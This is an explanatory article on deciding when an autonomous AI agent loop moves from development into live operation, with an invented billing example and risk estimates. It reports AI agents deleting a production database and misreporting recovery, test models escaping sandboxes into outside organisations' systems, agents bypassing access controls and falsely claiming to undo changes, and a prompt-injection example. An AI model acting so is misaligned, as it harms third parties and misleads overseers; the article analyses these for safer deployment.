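# Moving an autonomous agent loop from development into live operation: the decision and its sign-off

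## Agent loops, development and live operation

An agent loop is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through tools and reads the result, until a stopping rule ends the run. The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a command line or a program that sends email. Unlike older automation, an agent lets the model choose the next step. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes workflows, in which developers set the path in code beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A developer can list the steps a workflow may take by reading its code, but for an agent can list only the tools, not the order in which the model will use them or what it will do with each.

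Teams build and test an agent loop in development, where they intend to keep its errors within the team. They may later move it into live operation, where its actions reach systems, data or people outside the team. Someone has to decide whether to allow the move, and within what limits. Most of the terms used for that decision come from software engineering, but the loop itself needs more explanation.

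### The five parts of a loop

Most public writing on agent loops concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and test software. In June 2026 several well-known practitioners told developers to stop typing instructions to these agents one at a time and to design loops that issue the instructions instead. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) calls such a design a "loop specification", a bounded, reusable document that a person hands to an agent so that it pursues a goal without step-by-step prompting. It has five parts: a trigger, a goal, an execution phase, a verification and a stopping rule.

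The trigger starts a run. It can be a person, a schedule, or an event such as the arrival of a proposed code change. Runs triggered by a schedule or an event can start with nobody present. The goal is the state the run should reach. Macedo strongly prefers goals that can be checked with a number or a fixed rule, because they also determine when the loop should stop. A request for a Nobel-worthy novel provides no such stopping condition. Willison (2025) made a related point a year earlier in *Designing agentic loops*, describing coding agents as brute-force tools that suit problems a developer can reduce to a clear goal.

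Execution is the work itself, in which the model calls its tools, ideally through routines that someone has already named and tested. Verification checks the outcome, and Macedo gives it the most attention, ranking checks on a ladder of five levels:

1. a deterministic test, such as a program that either exits cleanly or does not;
2. a rule about the output, such as a required format;
3. evidence from the field, such as a customer's response, which is true but slow to arrive;
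4. a grade from an AI model working to a rubric;
5. a person's approval.

According to Macedo, only deterministic tests and rules let a loop run unattended, and a designer whose loop relies on a model's opinion should not claim the confidence that a deterministic test would justify.

The stopping rule ends the run in a named state: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, or out of budget. An error or running out of budget must never count as success. Because the model retains nothing between runs, the loop also keeps a memory on disk of its progress and past decisions. In Macedo's abstract, this memory replaces execution as one of the five parts, while the fuller definition lists it in addition to the five. Osmani's *Loop Engineering*, the blog post that named the practice, lists five different items, all pieces of tooling, such as scheduled automations and sub-agents.

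The word "loop" can mean the model's cycle of acting and reading results within a single run, or the surrounding arrangement that starts runs, checks them and starts more. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent loop" only for the cycle and treats the surrounding arrangement as a separate layer. Anyone who approves a loop for live operation is in effect approving both the cycle, which determines what the model does, and the arrangement, whose trigger determines how often it acts.

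Some engineers dismiss agent loops as "a renamed cron job", meaning a command that a computer runs on a fixed timetable. Macedo partly concedes this, saying that a task is a scheduled prompt and needs no loop if the result of one turn does not change the next action. The objection has some force against claims of novelty, but it matters less for approval, because a scheduled task that writes to a live database needs a decision too. As one commenter argued in the online discussion that Lulla and colleagues reviewed, an agent adds a worker whose behaviour is not deterministic and which therefore needs guardrails.

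### Building software and being part of it

An agent can help build software, or it can be a working part of the finished system. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, calls the building process the "how loop". It produces code, tests and other intermediate products, which people value only as a means to working software. Other people or programs can test, review and discard the code an agent writes there before anyone depends on it. When an agent is a working part of the system, its actions, such as changing a record, sending a message or moving money, take effect immediately.

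There is little evidence on how common either sort is. Lulla and colleagues searched 36,487 open-source code repositories in August 2026 and confirmed autonomous loops in 217 (0.59%). Of those, 180 ran in response to events in the repository, mostly to review proposed code changes, and 21 ran on a schedule. Most of these loops help build software. The search could not detect loops that developers schedule on local machines, and because it covered only open-source code, it was unlikely to find loops inside a company's billing or support system.

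Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that a person starts 78% of them. This is compatible with Lulla and colleagues' result because they excluded workflows that only a person could start, and because Macedo's catalogue contains published designs, which may not be in use.

The same loop can start as a development tool and end as a working part of the system. Lulla and colleagues report a classification from Osmani that orders loops by how much the developer has handed off. At first the developer reviews every turn, then hands off the stop condition, later the trigger, and finally the prompt.

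Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to the software development life cycle for companies that use Claude, follows a similar course. In its early stages, a person starts each piece of work. In its last stage, a fixed script monitors a measurement from the running product, such as the rate of server errors after a release, and calls Claude without human involvement when the figure leaves its normal range. At two standard deviations from the average, Claude may only read and diagnose. At three, it may propose a code change for review or start a procedure that people approved in advance, such as restoring the previous release. Claude, which began by writing the product's code, now also helps to keep the product running. As a vendor's advice, the playbook is better evidence of what Anthropic recommends than of what companies do.

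### Development, staging and production

An environment is a computer system, or set of systems, on which a program runs. A small project may have only one. Larger organisations usually have at least three: development, where engineers change the program; staging, where they test changes on a copy that matches the live system as closely as the team can manage; and production, the live system that customers or staff use. Data, credentials and users normally differ between environments.

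Development data is usually made up or copied, while production data is real. Fordham University's *Limitations on Production Data on Non-Production Environments Policy* defines a non-production environment as one that allows testing without affecting the university's operations, and production data as live and operational information. If a program corrupts a copy of a customer record, the customer's bill doesn't change, but a leak of the copy harms the customer's privacy as much as a leak of the original would.

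A US federal control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Use Of Live Or Operational Data*, requires organisations to approve and document any use of live data in pre-production environments, and to give any environment holding that data the same level of protection as the data itself. Payment card industry requirements, as summarised on withpci.pages.dev, ban the use of live card numbers in pre-production environments. The full standard makes an exception if the company protects the pre-production environment under all the rules that apply to its live card data.

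Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a person or program act on a system. *Separate Production and Development Environments (SS-08-031)* (2008), a standard from the Georgia Technology Authority in the US, sets out the usual rules for credentials and access. Production must be physically or logically separate from development and have different logons and passwords. Developers may enter production only to troubleshoot, if at all, and someone must record and monitor what they do there.

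For an agent loop this is probably the most important of the three differences, because a loop without production credentials cannot directly change a production record, whatever the model outputs. Anthropic similarly advises that the agent deploy software freely in development, while in production it prepares the release and a release manager authorises it. By default the agent's jobs hold no production credentials. The playbook is vague about staging, which it places "somewhere in the middle".

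Only the engineers use a development environment. Staging may add testers or a few selected customers, and production serves everyone who relies on the system. Real use also produces evidence that testing cannot. The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the card industry's rules, tells assessors that they cannot complete an assessment on a pre-production environment because they could not confirm, for instance, that the audit logs capture the necessary information. An environment's name does not always indicate what a program can reach from it. A staging system sometimes shares a database with production, which can make it hard to classify.

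### Gates, sign-off and the names for the decision

A gate is a point in a process that work cannot pass until stated conditions hold. Sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person who had the authority to refuse. That person is the signer, who gives or withholds approval and answers for the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place. The operator is the person or team that runs the loop once it is live and can stop it. In a small company the signer and the operator may be the same person. (Other writers use "operator" differently. Lulla and colleagues cite a scale of agent autonomy on which it names the role of the user who delegates least.)

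A process can have a gate without a sign-off. *The 12 Stages*, a guide to software releases, has two versions of its approval stage. Either a release manager reviews the release and signs it off, or the system approves it automatically, with no signer, once every quality check passes. Anthropic's playbook includes a sample script that runs before each of the agent's commands and blocks any that contains both "deploy" and "production" unless an approval value is present. The surrounding text calls for a named release manager, but the script tests only that the value is not empty, so a company that copied it would still have to tie the value to a person. The *Phase Gate Checklist*, written for a development process that uses agents, makes sign-off part of the gate. In its monitoring phase, an "Observability Agent" verifies six items, and the seventh is the technical lead's sign-off.

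The decision to put software into live operation has no single name. Engineers call it go-live, or promoting a version from one environment to the next. *The 12 Stages* calls it "release approval", and Anthropic calls it "release authorization". US federal agencies call it authorisation. The catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, refers to "authorizing officials" and to "ongoing authorization decisions" that draw on continuous monitoring. Unlike "go-live", the federal term therefore covers keeping a system in operation as well as starting it.

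"Phase-crossing decision" is a descriptive label for the deliberate choice to allow, limit or refuse a loop's move from development into live operation. The term is not standardised and does not appear in the standards above. The phase crossing is the move itself, which can happen without anyone deciding on it.

### An invented example: the billing loop

The following company, its loop and all the figures are invented. Each day the company's billing system rejects some records, for example because a tax code is missing or a discount has expired. Clerks have always corrected these records by hand, and the company's developers build a loop to do it. In each run the model reads a rejected record and its error message, looks up the customer's account, writes a correction and resubmits the record to the validation program. If the record fails again, the model uses the new error message in its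 next attempt, so the task passes Macedo's test for a real loop.

In development the loop makes 40 runs a day on copies of old failures that clerks have since corrected. A developer starts each run and can compare the result with the clerks' corrections. In live operation the loop would make 2,000 runs a day, triggered by incoming records, and would have write access to the real database.

| Part of the loop | In development | In live operation |
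|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer starts each of 40 daily runs | Each rejected record starts a run, 2,000 a day |
| Goal | A copied record passes validation and matches the clerk's correction | A real record passes validation and the right customer pays the right amount |
| Execution | The loop writes to a copy of the database | The loop writes to the real database |
| Verification | The validation program checks the record, then a developer compares it with the clerk's answer | The validation program checks the record; nobody reads it unless the company arranges for that |
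| Stopping rule | A blocked run goes back to the developer who started it | A blocked run goes to a queue that someone has to read |

The model, its instructions and nearly all of the code could be the same in both columns, and the change in execution may be just one new credential.

Verification is weaker in live operation, although the validation program is the same. In development, the loop's output can be checked against the clerk's correction, which is known to be right. In live operation, a record that failed a minute ago has no correction to compare against, and the validation program can only check the record's form. If the loop replaces an expired discount with a current one that the customer never had, the record will pass validation even though the bill is wrong.

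The stopping rule ends a run, but the next rejected record starts another, and 40 supervised runs would be unlikely to expose this gap. If a fault made the validation program reject every record, each run would stop correctly as blocked, but new runs would keep starting until someone switched off the trigger. In development the developer would start no more runs, but in live operation the company needs an operator who notices the fault and has the access to switch off the trigger.

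## What counts as moving a loop into live operation

Suppose the billing company installs its loop on a production server on a Monday, with writing switched off. On Thursday the team switches writing on and the loop corrects its first real record. Over the next month the clerks stop looking at rejected records, because the loop now deals with them. The company could date the move into live operation to any of these points, depending on whether it defines "live" by location, effect or reliance. A loop is live by location once it runs in the production environment, by effect once its actions reach things that people outside the team rely on, and by reliance once those people start to depend on its output.

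The choice of definition determines when somebody has to decide whether to approve the loop. A company that defined live operation by reliance could let the loop write to customers' bills for a month before anyone had to approve it. Six cases show where the definitions give different results.

| Case | By location | By effect | By reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running on live inputs | Live | Not live, provided nobody uses the output | Not live |
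| Rollout to 1% of cases | Live | Live | Barely live |
| Coding agent with production credentials | Not live | Live from its first action on production | Not live |
| Test agent with open internet access | Not live | Live once it affects an outside system | Not live |
| Tool used only inside the company | Depends on where it runs | Live if it affects colleagues outside the team | Live once colleagues depend on it |
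| Live loop with a new model, prompt or tool | Already live | Already live | Already live |

### Shadow running and the 1% rollout

In shadow running, a loop works on live inputs, but the team records its actions instead of carrying them out. The billing loop would read each rejected record as it arrived and log its proposed correction, while the clerks kept correcting records by hand. Even if the loop runs on a production server, a wrong proposal doesn't change anyone's bill. Microsoft's engineering guidance page *Shadow Testing* describes the technique as a way to reduce risk before going to production. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that help run online services, also places it one step below the first live actions.

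This classification holds only if the shadow loop has no side effects. *Testing in Production*, a software engineering guide, warns that a shadow system that writes to a database, sends email or charges payments affects real data even if the team discards its responses. The guide recommends checking every write path beforehand and either disabling it or redirecting it to a test area. A team could easily miss one write path in the billing loop, which resubmits each record to the validation program to check whether the correction worked. If the shadow version resubmits to the live program, a record that passes could become a bill, so the team would have to give the shadow loop a copy of the program.

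A shadow loop can also have effects through people. If the developers show the log to the clerks and the clerks begin to copy its proposals, the loop is changing bills through them. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether and how to deploy an agent, points out that recommendations can have consequential effects even when the agent executes nothing. This borderline case is common, at least in research. Of the 22 systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only advise a person, six investigate with read-only access, and two can change the systems they work on. If advice never counted as an effect, most of these systems could go into daily use without a phase crossing.

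In a limited rollout, which engineers call "canarying", the loop carries out its actions on only a small share of cases. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, together with an evaluation that helps the team decide whether to proceed. Although the rollout helps test the loop, it is already live operation, so the team should get approval before it starts. At 1%, the billing loop would handle only 20 records a day, half as many as in development, but those records belong to real customers, and a mistake would reach their bills. Extending the loop to all 2,000 records is a further decision, which can draw on what happened to the first few hundred.

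Software engineers already distinguish deploying a new version to production from releasing it to users. Google makes this distinction in its guide to deployment strategies and explains that a team can do the two separately or at once. A version that receives no traffic can be in production without affecting anyone.

### Tools that only the company uses

Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. Google sometimes makes 70 launches a week by that count. The definition depends on what the code does rather than where it runs, but it is too narrow for agent loops. A loop that changed staff pay records would never count as a launch, because nobody outside the company would see a change. Harmful actions that affect customers may also go unseen. If the billing loop applies the wrong discount, neither the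 customer nor the company may notice.

An internal tool goes live when it starts to affect people outside the team that built it, even if they work for the same company. A loop that sorts its developers' own bug reports is still in development, because its errors affect only the developers, who can correct them. Once it starts closing reports that the sales staff filed, it is in live operation, even if no customer is ever affected. The EU AI Act's term, "putting into service", also covers systems that a company supplies for its own use. In a company so small that everyone belongs to the team, the loop goes live when it starts to affect customers, suppliers or other outsiders.

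### Live effects that nobody decided on

A coding agent on a developer's laptop may hold production credentials but only edit tests all week. Judged by its effects, it enters live operation when it first acts on the production system. The decision is due before then, when somebody is about to give the agent access, because its first action may already do damage. The billing loop might use its access within minutes of getting it, but a coding agent could hold an unused credential for months.

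Replit, whose AI agent builds apps from plain-language instructions, had a case of this kind in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the head of SaaStr.AI, was building an app with the agent. On 18 July he wrote, in a post that SFist (2025) reproduced, that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable".

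Replit did not then have the separation that Masad's words imply. It was using the same database for preview, testing and production, heise online reported in *Artificial intelligence*. The agent needed no special credential to reach live data, because every write it made in development also went to the production database.

The damage was smaller than the first posts suggested. Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025), despite the agent's message that a rollback was impossible. heise online reported that he later said the deleted data was real but the app was a demo, and that he had lost about 100 hours of work. It is doubtful that the agent was live under the reliance definition, since few people can have depended on a demo. Masad still treated the deletion as a failure that his company had to make impossible.

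Replit began to separate development from production databases that weekend, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described the feature as in beta. The company also announced better rollback and a planning-only mode, in which the agent cannot touch live code. In its current documentation, Replit says that every app has two databases and that the agent cannot modify the production one. However, when a user publishes the app, Replit applies to the production database any structural changes that the user made with the agent in development, including deleted columns and tables. An agent's mistake could therefore still remove live data, but only after a person publishes the app, so how much protection this gives depends on whether that person checks the changes first.

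A year later two AI laboratories disclosed that tests of their models' hacking ability had affected real organisations. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that models in an internal evaluation had escaped an environment designed to isolate them and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models in misconfigured evaluations had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the models connected to the internet.

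In all three cases the people in charge regarded the work as development or testing, and nobody had decided to go live, but this did not limit what the agents could reach. Nobody outside the teams depended on the laboratories' test agents, so a definition based on location or reliance would class those incidents as development. This is a strong reason to define live operation by effect instead. The organisations whose systems the models entered had as much interest in a prior decision as any customer of a live product, and arguably more, since they had no dealings with the test.

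The label also led both laboratories to take weaker precautions. They ran the models without the safeguards that protect their released products, because they wanted to measure what the underlying models could do. Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. It also found that its models, having read that they were in a simulation, mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything, so a loop can evidently move into live operation without either side knowing for months.

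An earlier decision could have achieved more in some of these cases than in others. Asking where the Replit agent's writes went would have revealed the shared database. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet access path would have helped it find its misconfiguration sooner, so a signer who insisted on that check might have prevented the incidents. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, which a list of the access they had been given would not have revealed. A team with a capable agent therefore has to ask how well the barrier would hold, as well as what the agent is allowed to reach. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the incidents, and it now argues that evaluation environments increasingly need the same security standard as any other system where its models run.

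### When a live loop changes

None of the definitions covers replacing the model in a live loop. If the billing company swaps the model behind its loop, the loop still runs in the same place, writes to the same database and serves the same people. It is already live by every definition, so the swap doesn't appear to count as a new move into live operation. Yet the new model may make different mistakes, and whoever approved the loop saw evidence about the old one.

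*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a survey of the security of open agent systems, separates deployment from operation because treating them as one phase hides failures that appear only after rollout. According to the survey, someone may install a tool once and leave it running across many sessions while its permissions and policies change.

One solution is to tie the approval to an exact version. Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe such a rule in *Loop Engineering*, a separate paper from the repository study of the same name by Lulla and colleagues. They work at MewDesign, which sells an AI design product and uses five agent loops to plan, write, review and test its code. There, a person approves one version of the code for one action in one environment. If the code changes, the approval lapses, even if the proposed change keeps its name and purpose, and approval for the test environment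 never counts for production. In one episode, new code arrived after approval, and the workflow blocked reuse of the earlier test results. This is a single episode from a company's account of its own system, but it shows that the rule can work in practice.

Applied to a live loop, the rule would define "the loop" as one particular combination of model, instructions, tools and access. Changing any of these would put a new loop into live operation, whether or not anyone had decided to do so. This fills the gap in the definitions, but a strict reading would reopen the approval even when someone corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt.

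Other writers leave more to judgement. Cuneo and colleagues propose that a change in the model, data, tools, scale or authority, among other things, should trigger a reassessment limited to what the change affects. They would require a new decision to expand what the agent may do, but would let the organisation narrow or suspend its activity as a protective response. Zhao and colleagues would revoke an agent's promotion when the evidence, the interface or the agent's operating limits change materially, and return it to shadow running if, for example, unsupported actions become more frequent. They don't give a threshold for "materially", and it is hard to see how a general one could exist. For the billing loop, a new model or a tool that issues refunds would surely count. A reworded instruction is harder to judge, since small changes of wording can alter what a model does, but rerunning the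 tests would probably take less effort than debating whether the change is material.

Some changes also happen without notice. Zhao and colleagues caution that the interface through which an agent acts can change while the model's name stays the same. An operator who watches only for a new model name will miss these changes.

### The definition that remains

The definition based on effect is the best of the three, but it needs two additions. It has to include indirect effects, which happen when people act on the loop's output, as the reliance definition does. It also has to apply to a specific combination of model, instructions, tools and access. A loop therefore moves into live operation when that combination first affects systems, data or people outside the team that built it, directly or indirectly. The decision must be made before the loop gets the access or audience that makes such effects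 possible.

Where a loop runs is still a useful practical trigger. Effects are hard to observe, but a company can list its production credentials and refuse to issue one to an agent without sign-off. This rule would catch most moves into live operation with little effort. It would have missed the laboratory incidents. It would also have missed the Replit incident, because the agent reached production through a database that was also used for development.

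The definition leaves several things to judgement, starting with how small an effect can be before it stops counting. A loop in development that fetches a public web page reaches somebody else's server, but nobody would call it live for that reason. It seems sensible to count an action if it changes something, exposes private information or places a noticeable load on a system, so reading data can count. In the most serious of the Anthropic incidents, the models gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, and it would make little sense to call that harmless because they had not altered the rows.

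How much the loop's advice influences the work also varies. It hardly affects a clerk who glances at the proposal and then works out the correction independently, but a clerk who approves every proposal unread has in effect handed the work to the loop. Most cases will fall between these two, and the same clerk may drift from one to the other. A cautious team would treat the loop as live from the day it shows proposals to people who are free to act on them.

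When a customer buys an agent, it can be unclear whether "live operation" refers to the vendor's release or the customer's own use. Replit's agent had been live for as long as the company had sold it, since it acted on customers' data. From Lemkin's side, as a customer, it was not yet live because he was still building his app. Both views are right, and each involves a separate decision. Replit had to decide what its agent could reach on any customer's account, and a customer has to decide whether to give the agent access to data that the customer's own users depend on. Lemkin could hardly have made the second decision well if he did not know that development and production shared a database.

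### Model release, code merge and action approval

Companies already make several decisions that resemble this one, and it is easy to assume that one of them covers it.

Releasing a model makes it available to users outside the laboratory that trained it. Cuneo and colleagues observe that the same model can power a read-only assistant or an agent with authority to change operational records, and that an evaluation of the model alone cannot justify either use. The laboratory that released the billing loop's model knows nothing about the company's discounts, its database or who reads the queue of blocked runs. A loop can also have live effects without any model release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the main driver of that incident was an internal-only research model, which OpenAI had earlier said it never intended to release. A review required only before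 release would never have covered that model.

A code merge adds a proposed change to a shared body of code. The person who approves it judges the code the agent has written, not what the agent may do, and an agent that writes code for a live product may have no access to the live system. Pang and colleagues treat the merge, the request to deploy and the confirmed running of the new version as separate states. MewDesign began separating them after its deployment system accepted a request before the running software had changed.

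A merge coincides with a phase crossing in two situations. First, some companies deploy merged code automatically, so an agent allowed to merge its own changes can alter the live system without any further step. At MewDesign, only people may merge code into the production path or deploy to production. Second, the merged code may contain the instructions or tool list of a loop that is already live. Approving the merge then replaces part of that loop, perhaps without the reviewer realising it.

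Action approval is a person's consent to a single step of a running agent, such as one payment. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate how this differs from approving live operation with a fictional bank whose assistant prepares payments for customers. The customer approves each payment, including its exact payee and amount, and must approve it again if any detail changes. The bank decides whether the assistant may operate at all, on which accounts, with which tools and up to what limits. A customer approving an electricity bill doesn't see those decisions and has no authority over them.

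A series of individual approvals also cannot replace the bank's decision, which has to cover actions that happen at the same time, their order and the total exposure they create. If the assistant later gained the power to invest, each trade might be acceptable on its own, but together the trades could use up money reserved for a bill the customer had already approved. The framework is untested, as its paper acknowledges, but this point doesn't depend on testing it. A clerk at the billing company who approves one correction has checked only one record and hasn't agreed to let the loop attempt 2,000 corrections a day.

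Whoever approves a loop for live operation can still require a person's consent for every consequential action, as the fictional bank does with payments. Dropping that requirement later would expand what the loop may do, so it would need a separate decision.

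## How the risk changes after the move

The billing loop might make no more mistakes per run in live operation than in development, but it would run far more often, and its mistakes would affect real customers. Some changes that come with live operation make errors more likely, while others make each error more harmful or harder to find.

### Inputs that nobody chose

In development, the team picks the test cases. The billing loop runs on old failures that clerks have already solved, so it never receives a new kind of failure. In live operation, it receives whatever the billing system rejects that day, which may include records from a tariff the company introduced last week. If the loop misreads that tariff once, it will probably misread it every time. If a tenth of the 2,000 records rejected each day involved the new tariff, the loop would then get 200 wrong a day, however well it had handled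 the old ones.

Some inputs are hostile. A language model reads its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in the data, which is called prompt injection. A customer who can type into a notes field could write there that the highest discount applies, and the loop might apply it. Once a phrase works, the customer can reuse it and tell others, so an error rate from ordinary test cases is a poor measure of this risk. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) explains that security tests need adversarial inputs, which are hard to construct systematically. It cites evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover security, performance, resilience and similar qualities.

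### Real permissions

A loop's credentials limit the damage it can do directly. The billing loop needs to correct only one record at a time, but its database account may allow it to change the whole customer table. One badly formed command could then alter every customer's discount. In development, that command would change only a copy of the data, which the team would restore.

Telling the model to stay within its task is a weak substitute for giving it an account with narrow permissions. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 16,586 issues that users had filed about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary, non-malicious use. In 221 of them the agent broke an explicit instruction, and in 100 it bypassed an access control. One developer asked an agent to patch a live web service and told it to only add code. The agent changed a configuration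 file anyway, the service failed to start, and the agent wrongly reported that it had undone the change. People file such issues when something has gone wrong, so the counts show what kinds of failure occur but not how often agents fail.

### Volume

Suppose that 0.5% of the billing loop's runs end in a harmful error. In development, at 40 runs a day, that is one error every five days, affecting only copied data. In live operation, at 2,000 runs a day, it is 10 errors a day on real records. The developers would see about four errors in 20 days, and the live loop would make that many in under ten hours.

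If the company takes three days to discover the problem and stop the loop, 30 records are already wrong:

wrong records = runs per day × harmful-error rate × days until discovery

The formula gives an average for errors that occur independently. Errors with a common cause occur together, so a real case can be far from that average, as with the misread tariff.

### Slower discovery

In live operation, an error can stay hidden until someone has a reason to look. A wrong discount, for example, can pass validation, so the first person to notice it may be a customer reading a monthly bill.

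*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents delays of this kind in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the live system failed while every automated check showed it as healthy. The incidents lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. In the longest incident, a backup failed because the operating system denied it access. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that looked normal.

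This is one system, studied by the person who runs it, and the sample leaves out failures that the tests caught. The study therefore can't show how often tests miss a fault, but it does show that a fault can go undetected for two months while thousands of tests pass.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up study of the same system, tried using a second AI model to read the output and catch such incidents. Of the 24 incidents recorded by then, only 3 were clearly ones that such a model could catch. Another 5 were partly detectable, and the other 16 had left nothing in the output to read.

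Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026 with Claude Code, a product with far more users and engineers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about declining quality to three changes in the live product:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the product faster. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it accepted. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April.
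- On 26 March it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions left idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent kept forgetting why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

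The first change was a misjudged trade-off, but the other two were failures that testing had missed. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Early complaints were also hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback, a problem that Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had described the previous September. A company can therefore take weeks to recognise a fault that many users are reporting.

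### Actions that cannot be undone

A developer can reset a test database, but a live loop may do things that a reset can't undo, such as sending an email, paying out money or deleting the only copy of a file. Al Hasan and Biswas classed 134 of their 547 cases as destructive operations, meaning the agent had permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation.

Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that customers' agents took through Claude, and judged only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could see little of the systems around each agent. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, so the irreversible share could be much higher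 for a loop that writes to customers.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse when they are caught early. If the billing company finds a wrong discount before the bill goes out, a clerk edits one field. If it finds the error a week later, it may owe a refund and an apology, and some customers will have left.

### Which safeguard gains most

Suppose the billing company can fully reverse 80% of the loop's harmful errors once it finds them. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the error rate at 0.5%.

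| Case | Wrong records at discovery | Errors beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 2,000 runs a day, three days to discovery, 80% reversible | 30 | 6 |
| Volume cut to 1,000 runs a day | 15 | 3 |
| Volume cut to 20 runs a day, a 1% rollout | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Discovery after one day | 10 | 2 |
| Discovery after 30 days, through monthly bills | 300 | 60 |
| 95% of errors reversible | 30 | 1.5 |

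Cutting volume to 1% reduces the damage by far the most, but it also removes 99% of the benefit. The number of errors per correct record stays the same, so a small rollout makes sense mainly as a temporary measure while the company learns more. Finding errors sooner and reversing them more effectively reduces the damage without reducing the useful work.

For this loop, discovery time probably deserves attention first. The three-day figure is a guess, and if the company relies on customers' complaints to find errors, the damage is ten times larger. The company also can't reverse an error until someone finds it. Checking a few dozen corrections against customers' contracts each day might catch a common fault, but it could easily miss a rare one.

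If a loop sends payments or emails, finding a mistake quickly may not undo it. The company may not recover a mistaken payment even if it finds the mistake within the hour, so it would have to limit the number and size of payments or check them before they are sent.

### Other systems and other people

A billing record that the loop corrects feeds the invoice, the payment request, the tax return and perhaps a sales forecast. If the correction is wrong, each may copy the error, and the company then has to repair all of them. The error can also affect later corrections, because the loop looks up the customer's account before it writes one. In April, it could treat a discount that it granted by mistake in March as evidence that the customer is entitled to it.

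When the next system is also a language model, it may turn an error into something believable. In one of Wu's incidents, a nightly job was drawing on about 290 stored notes when a fault filled its intermediate results with error messages. The model that was supposed to find connections in those results wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face that never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. An ordinary program would more likely have crashed or printed the error messages, which would have been easier to notice.

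The move also changes who bears the consequences of mistakes. In development, it is usually the people who take the risk. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer whose agent set up an oversized cloud database for a small development dataset. Six months later he received a bill for $2,400, when the work should have cost about $30. He had chosen to use the agent and had a strong reason to find out what went wrong.

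The billing company's customers didn't choose to use the loop. The company saves its clerks' time, but an overcharged customer loses money and has to spend time on the phone to get it back. The company therefore has less incentive to look for errors than the harm justifies. Complaints won't fully correct this, because some customers don't read their bills and those who were undercharged have no reason to call.

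### What agents in live use look like

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied how teams deal with these risks. Between April and November 2025, they collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams with systems in production or pilot use. Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about systems at those stages. Every question was optional, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

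Of 60 of these agent systems, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. The way errors accumulate may be the reason. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and no later step repairs a mistake, a run of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, but a run of 40 steps succeeds only 67% of the time. Real agents sometimes correct themselves, but Huo and colleagues point out that an early misunderstanding can also spread through the later steps and become visible only at the end.

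People also do most of the evaluation. Among 31 systems, 74% rely on human checks, 52% use a model as a judge and 42% use fixed rules, and many teams combine methods. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams have no formal benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and depend on user feedback and comparisons between versions.

Practitioners name reliability as the main difficulty. In the survey, 38% ranked "core technical performance" first, against 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Only 29 people answered, and the category also includes speed and scalability, so the interviews are probably better evidence. The teams interviewed said they restricted what their agents could do because they could not otherwise make them reliable enough. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent follows a structure that developers set in advance, so many of these systems are closer to workflows than to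 agents as Anthropic defines them. Several teams started with their own employees as users because errors there were less serious.

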